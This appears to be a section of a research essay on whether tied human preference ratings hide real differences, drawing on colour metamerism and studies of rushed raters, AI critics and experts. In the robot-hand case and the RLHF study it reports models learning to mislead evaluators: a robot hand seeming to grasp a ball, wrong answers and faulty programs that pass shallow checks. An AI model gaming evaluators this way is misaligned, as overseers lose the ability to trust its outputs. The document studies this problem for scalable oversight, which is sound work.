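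Ties also depend on who is rating. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) reports that some annotators in an aesthetic comparison task never answered "tie", while one did so 25.7% of the time. Annotators with higher tie rates agreed less with the group's consensus, which suggests that they sometimes answered "tie" when others could see a difference. A sample of ties drawn mostly from these annotators would make people's first ratings look coarser than they usually are.

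Other ties seem to reflect outcomes that really are close. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) examined ties in Chatbot Arena votes. Among pairs of models that voters liked almost equally, the median tie rate was 21.1%, and ties became rarer as the gap between the models grew. But the gap is calculated from the same voters' choices, so a flaw that voters never notice would affect neither the gap nor the number of ties.

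### Colours that match in one light

For colour, researchers have measured how often things that look the same later look different. Two surfaces can match under one light and differ under another, which is called metamerism. It happens because the eye reduces a whole spectrum of light to the responses of three kinds of cone cell. The response of cone type $k$ is

$$c_k = \sum_{\lambda} E(\lambda)\,R(\lambda)\,S_k(\lambda), \qquad k = 1, 2, 3,$$

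where $E(\lambda)$ is the amount of light at wavelength $\lambda$, $R(\lambda)$ is the share of it that the surface reflects, and $S_k(\lambda)$ is how sensitive the cone is to it. Two surfaces match exactly if all three sums are equal, even if they reflect individual wavelengths very differently.

A change of light can separate two surfaces that looked the same. In a toy example with two wavelengths and an eye with one kind of cone, one surface reflects 80% of the first wavelength and 20% of the second, and another reflects 50% of each. If the light contains one unit of each wavelength and the cone is equally sensitive to both, each surface produces a response of 1. If the light changes to 1.5 units of the first wavelength and 0.5 of the second, the responses become 1.3 and 1, so the eye can now distinguish surfaces that were in the same equivalence class under the first light.

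Foster, Amano and colleagues (2006), in *Frequency of metamerism in natural scenes*, estimated how common this is. They photographed 50 outdoor scenes in Portugal with a camera that recorded the spectrum at every point. From each scene they sampled 3,000 points, which make about 4.5 million pairs. They calculated how each pair would look in bluish light from the north sky and in reddish light from a setting sun, allowing for the eye's adjustment to each.

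Only about one in a million to one in ten thousand of all pairs of points matched at first and then differed, depending on how large the new difference had to be. The share is this small mostly because two points chosen at random rarely match. In scenes with a lot of vegetation, only about one pair in 3,800 did. But an abstraction merges only the pairs that match, so the relevant figure is the share of matching pairs that later differ. Foster and colleagues put this at roughly 1% to 10%, and at the lowest criterion in their main analysis it was more than half.

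Their simulation changed only the colour of the light. Outdoors, the sun also moves, shadows shift and light strikes surfaces at new angles. Foster (2025), in *Frequency of mismatching surface colors in the wild*, compared real images of 18 scenes taken 1 to 15 minutes apart, and also simulated a change in colour alone for the same scenes. These are the shares of matching pairs that later differed:

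| Size of the new difference | 2006, vegetated scenes | 2006, other scenes | 2025, colour of light only | 2025, real change in light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above the threshold for noticing | 65% | 52% | 26% | 63% |
| At least four times the threshold | 4% | 1.5% | 0.016% | 6% |

The two studies use different colour scales, so comparisons within each study are more reliable than comparisons between them. Some pairs in the upper row started just below the threshold and needed only a slight change to cross it. The lower row excludes these pairs, so it is a better guide to how often a match hides a large difference.

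Whether people find a difference depends heavily on how they look again. Changing only the colour of the light in these scenes would almost never reveal a large difference between matching pairs, but waiting a few minutes for the natural light to change would reveal one in about 6% of them. In four scenes that Foster followed for over four hours, the estimated share of matching pairs that differed by at least four times the threshold rose from 1% after a minute to 12% after an hour and 34% after four hours.

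Some new differences come from viewing conditions rather than the surfaces themselves. In one of Foster's examples, two patches match, then differ while a shadow passes over them, then match again. A rater who saw only the middle image might wrongly conclude that the patches were made of different materials. Similarly, a rater who looks again at two medical answers might separate them because one now appears in a clearer font.

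No observers took part in either study. Both calculate what a standard observer could see, using a sharp threshold and no noise, so they don't need a control group that simply looks again. The percentages measure only whether people could notice a difference, not how often they would gain a preference. A tailor matching a sleeve to a jacket would care if the colours differed in sunlight, but a hiker comparing two leaves probably would not. The percentages also vary so much from scene to scene (18% to 98% at the lower criterion) that applying them to anything other than colour would be unwise.

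### Raters with three minutes

A change of viewpoint can also separate AI behaviours. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* describes a 2017 case in which raters watched videos of a simulated robot hand. They sometimes thought the hand was grasping a ball when it was only in front of the ball, and rewarded it for success. A side view would presumably have shown the gap. The raters wanted the hand to grasp the ball, so in this case noticing the difference would also have changed their preference.

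*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied a similar problem with answers that take time to check. In one task, a language model answered a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) and argued for its answer. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which of two answers was correct. Three to five other people had already determined the correct answer without a time limit. In another task, programming students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked. The correct verdict came from automatic tests, an average of 34 per program.

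The team then trained the models to earn higher rewards. For the reading task they used two reward models, one based on Chatbot Arena votes and another on human evaluations of similar answers. For programming they rewarded passing the two easiest tests, since the students usually wrote only two or three simple tests of their own. People evaluated outputs from before and after training:

| Task and source of reward | Evaluators wrong, before → after | Wrong outputs approved, before → after |
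|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, evaluations of similar answers | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Evaluators approved the trained models' outputs more often, but the outputs were hardly more correct. An abstraction that kept only the evaluators' verdicts would therefore put many wrong answers in the same class as right ones, and training would move more wrong answers into that class. Less effort does not explain the higher approval rate, since the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds on average, compared with 540).

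Before training, faulty programs typically failed the first test a student wrote, but after training, some passed every test the student wrote. In one example, the student's tests found the fault in the original model's program, which passed 58.3% of the full set of tests, but not in the trained model's program, which passed only 26.8%. When the team rewarded a model for actual correctness instead, it misled evaluators far less often when it was wrong.

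This is good evidence that rushed judgement merges outcomes that careful judgement separates. It is less direct evidence about ties, because different people made the quick and the careful judgements, each evaluator saw a question only once, and the team did not select pairs that people had rated equal. The evaluators also judged correctness, with a bonus for getting it right, rather than saying which answer they preferred. It is safe to assume that people who ask for a program prefer one that works, but a mistake that careful readers find in a poem or a holiday plan may matter much less.

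### Raters with evidence or another judge's reasons

If people miss differences because checking is hard, help with checking should reveal some of them. Researchers have tested AI-written critiques as a form of help since at least 2022, when Saunders and colleagues included subtle, misleading errors in their tests. Wen and colleagues note that most later studies of such help have not included errors of this kind. Results have been mixed. CriticGPT, a 2024 model that criticises other models' outputs, did better than individual people, but teams of people and CriticGPT did no better than CriticGPT alone.

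That summary comes from *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study that also includes a larger experiment of its own. Raters judged whether sentences written by the language model Gemini were accurate, and the researchers compared their verdicts with high-quality human labels. An AI fact-checker also rated each sentence 50 times. The most relevant results concern 280 sentences on which no more than 62% of the fact-checker's valid answers agreed. These are the closest the study has to tied pairs, although the AI's answers were split rather than the raters'.

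Separate groups of raters saw different amounts of the fact-checker's work. Raters who saw none of it judged 69.3% of these sentences correctly, compared with 73.3% for those who saw only its search results and quotations from web pages. Raters who were also shown its reasoning, verdict or confidence did not do significantly better than those who saw none of its work.

Evidence also made pooling more useful. The majority vote of unassisted raters was right on 71.3% of the uncertain sentences. In a later round, raters who saw the evidence were right 75.1% of the time individually and 84.5% by majority vote. Some of this gain may come from practice, since people from earlier rounds could take part again. Still, the gain fits the objection that pooling cannot recover a fact most raters lack.

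On the full set of 1,918 sentences, practice alone raised unassisted raters' accuracy from 75.1% in the first round to 82.7% in the last. The evidence no longer helped the more experienced raters, and the fact-checker's full output, with its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate. A researcher who compared unassisted ratings from the first round with assisted ratings from the last would have mistaken the effect of practice for a benefit of assistance. The control group in a re-rating test therefore needs as much practice as the group that gets help.

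*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) comes closer to the re-rating test because the same people rated everything twice. Twelve people with teaching experience watched 12 teaching videos and scored each from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. In a second round, they saw an AI judge's scores and reasons and could revise their own scores. Where the researchers had left the AI judge's scores unaltered, the raters' average error fell from 0.87 points to 0.73. Their agreement with each other rose from 0.38 to 0.50, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

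One video on cell division said that DNA replicates in prophase I, when it replicates earlier, in interphase. All 12 experts had accepted the explanation as essentially correct, though one said they did not know enough biology to judge it. Until the AI judge identified the mistake, these experts' accuracy ratings could not reliably have separated this video from one that got the biology right, so the mistake was a hidden difference. Unlike a difference in colour, it bears directly on what the experts were trying to judge, because teaching something false makes a lesson worse.

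Such cases may be uncommon. Dong and colleagues found 16 scores for which the final reference differed from the experts' average by at least 0.8 points toward the AI's assessment. They treat 16 as an upper limit on the problems the AI found and the experts missed, since some may reflect disagreement among the experts.

The study has no group that rated the videos again without the AI, so practice may explain part of the improvement, as the researchers acknowledge. The reference scores are also partly circular, because the person who set them had read the AI's comments. When the team instead used averages of the experts' own blind ratings as the reference, the improvement shrank to between 0.05 and 0.10 points. The experts gave scores and did not compare tied pairs, so the results don't show how many ties would have become preferences.

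### Experts and general readers

Another way to look closer is to ask people who have learned what to look for. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) does this for literary writing. Three readers with a master's degree in creative writing and about 20 college-educated general readers judged each pair of excerpts, one by a human and one by an AI. They said which was better written or which better captured an author's style, and explained why. These judgments are close to preferences, unlike those made in fact-checking.

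A researcher could use such data to look for pairs on which the general readers split evenly but the experts agree. Three experts who guessed at random would all pick the same excerpt a quarter of the time, so agreement on a single pair is weak evidence. If the experts agreed on 60% of the evenly split pairs, that would be good evidence that they respond to something the general readers miss or weigh differently.

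A writing course teaches people both to notice clichés and to dislike them, so the ratings of people who have taken one would not show that general readers would come to care about clichés. A general reader who learned only to spot them might enjoy the book just as much. To find out, the researcher would have to point out the clichés to the general readers and ask them again. Written reasons help because they show whether a reader mentioned a feature before anyone pointed it out.

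### Discovery or persuasion

A rater who changes their mind after reading a critique may have noticed a real difference or may have been swayed by a confident critic. Counting changed ratings does not distinguish these cases. Agreement between raters does not either, because a misleading comment can make raters agree as easily as a helpful one can. The increased agreement among the teaching experts is therefore weak evidence that they had learned something.

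A good test is to see what happens when the helper is wrong. If help leads to discovery, raters should become more accurate when the helper is right and should not become less accurate when it is wrong. If it merely persuades them, they will follow the helper in both cases. Jain and colleagues divided their results in this way. The table gives the share of uncertain sentences that raters judged correctly:

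| What raters saw | Fact-checker right | Fact-checker wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than nothing |
| Two opposed cases | No significant change | No significant change |

Raters who saw only the evidence showed the pattern expected from discovery. Those who also saw the reasoning and verdict improved most when the fact-checker was right, but they also followed it when it was wrong, so much of their improvement was probably persuasion. Testing only a reliable fact-checker would have hidden this and led to a recommendation to show the verdict. However, Jain and colleagues point out that the fact-checker can quote good evidence and still draw the wrong conclusion from it, so raters who did well in those cases may have had accurate information in front of them.

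Dong and colleagues tested the same thing by planting errors. They raised or lowered some of the AI judge's scores by at least two points and analysed 26 of these errors. The experts were warned in the instructions that the AI could be wrong, but did not know that anyone had altered the scores. They clearly rejected 44% of the altered scores, compared with 10% of the accurate ones. They caught larger errors more often, rejecting 29% of two-point errors and 55% of four-point errors.

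The experts revised 17% of their ratings after seeing an accurate AI score and 21% after seeing a planted error. Counting revisions alone would make wrong advice look slightly more informative than right advice. The important measure is whether a revision moves towards the correct score, which researchers can check when they plant the errors. The low rates also show that people can recognise a problem without changing their rating, so an abstraction that predicts the second-round ratings would still miss some of what the experts had noticed.

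Opposed critiques can separate discovery from persuasion even when nobody knows which outcome is better. Suppose 100 raters have tied answers A and B. Half of them then read a critique of A, and half read an equally skilful critique of B. Let $p_1$ be the share who prefer B after the critique of A, and $p_2$ the share who prefer B after the critique of B. Then

$$\text{shared lean} = \frac{p_1 + p_2}{2} - \frac12, \qquad \text{push} = \frac{p_1 - p_2}{2}.$$

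If $p_1$ is 80% and $p_2$ is 20%, the lean is zero and the push is 30 percentage points. Raters have adopted whichever criticism they read, and there is no reason to separate the answers. If $p_1$ is 80% and $p_2$ is 70%, the lean towards B is 25 points and the push is only 5. Most raters prefer B even after reading the case against it, which suggests that they have found a difference between the answers. The calculation assumes that the critiques are equally skilful. If the critique of A was better written, its effect could look like a shared lean towards B.

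In Jain and colleagues' study, some raters read two opposed cases at once. This seems to have protected them from following a wrong verdict, but it did not make them more accurate than raters without help. According to Jain and colleagues' summary of earlier research, debate helps only when one side knows something the judge does not.

When raters discuss outcomes, the group may settle on the view of its best-informed member or of its loudest. To tell which, a researcher could give one member of each group a claim about the outcomes that is true in half the groups and false in the rest, and let everyone check it. If the other members accept the claim only when it is true, the discussion has helped them discover something. All members should record their ratings privately before and after the discussion, because people may go along with a group in public without changing their minds. Asking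 them again individually a week later would show whether the new preference lasts.

These tests work best when there is a fact to check. A researcher can plant a false claim about lead or a wrong accuracy score, but no answer is wrong when a shopper comes to prefer one white paint after an hour with the samples. The researcher can still cover the labels, and picking the same paint again would show that the shopper can see the difference and isn't choosing by name. The researcher could also ask shoppers who never studied the samples to live with each paint for a month. If they come to prefer the same one, the preference does not depend on the hour of close inspection.
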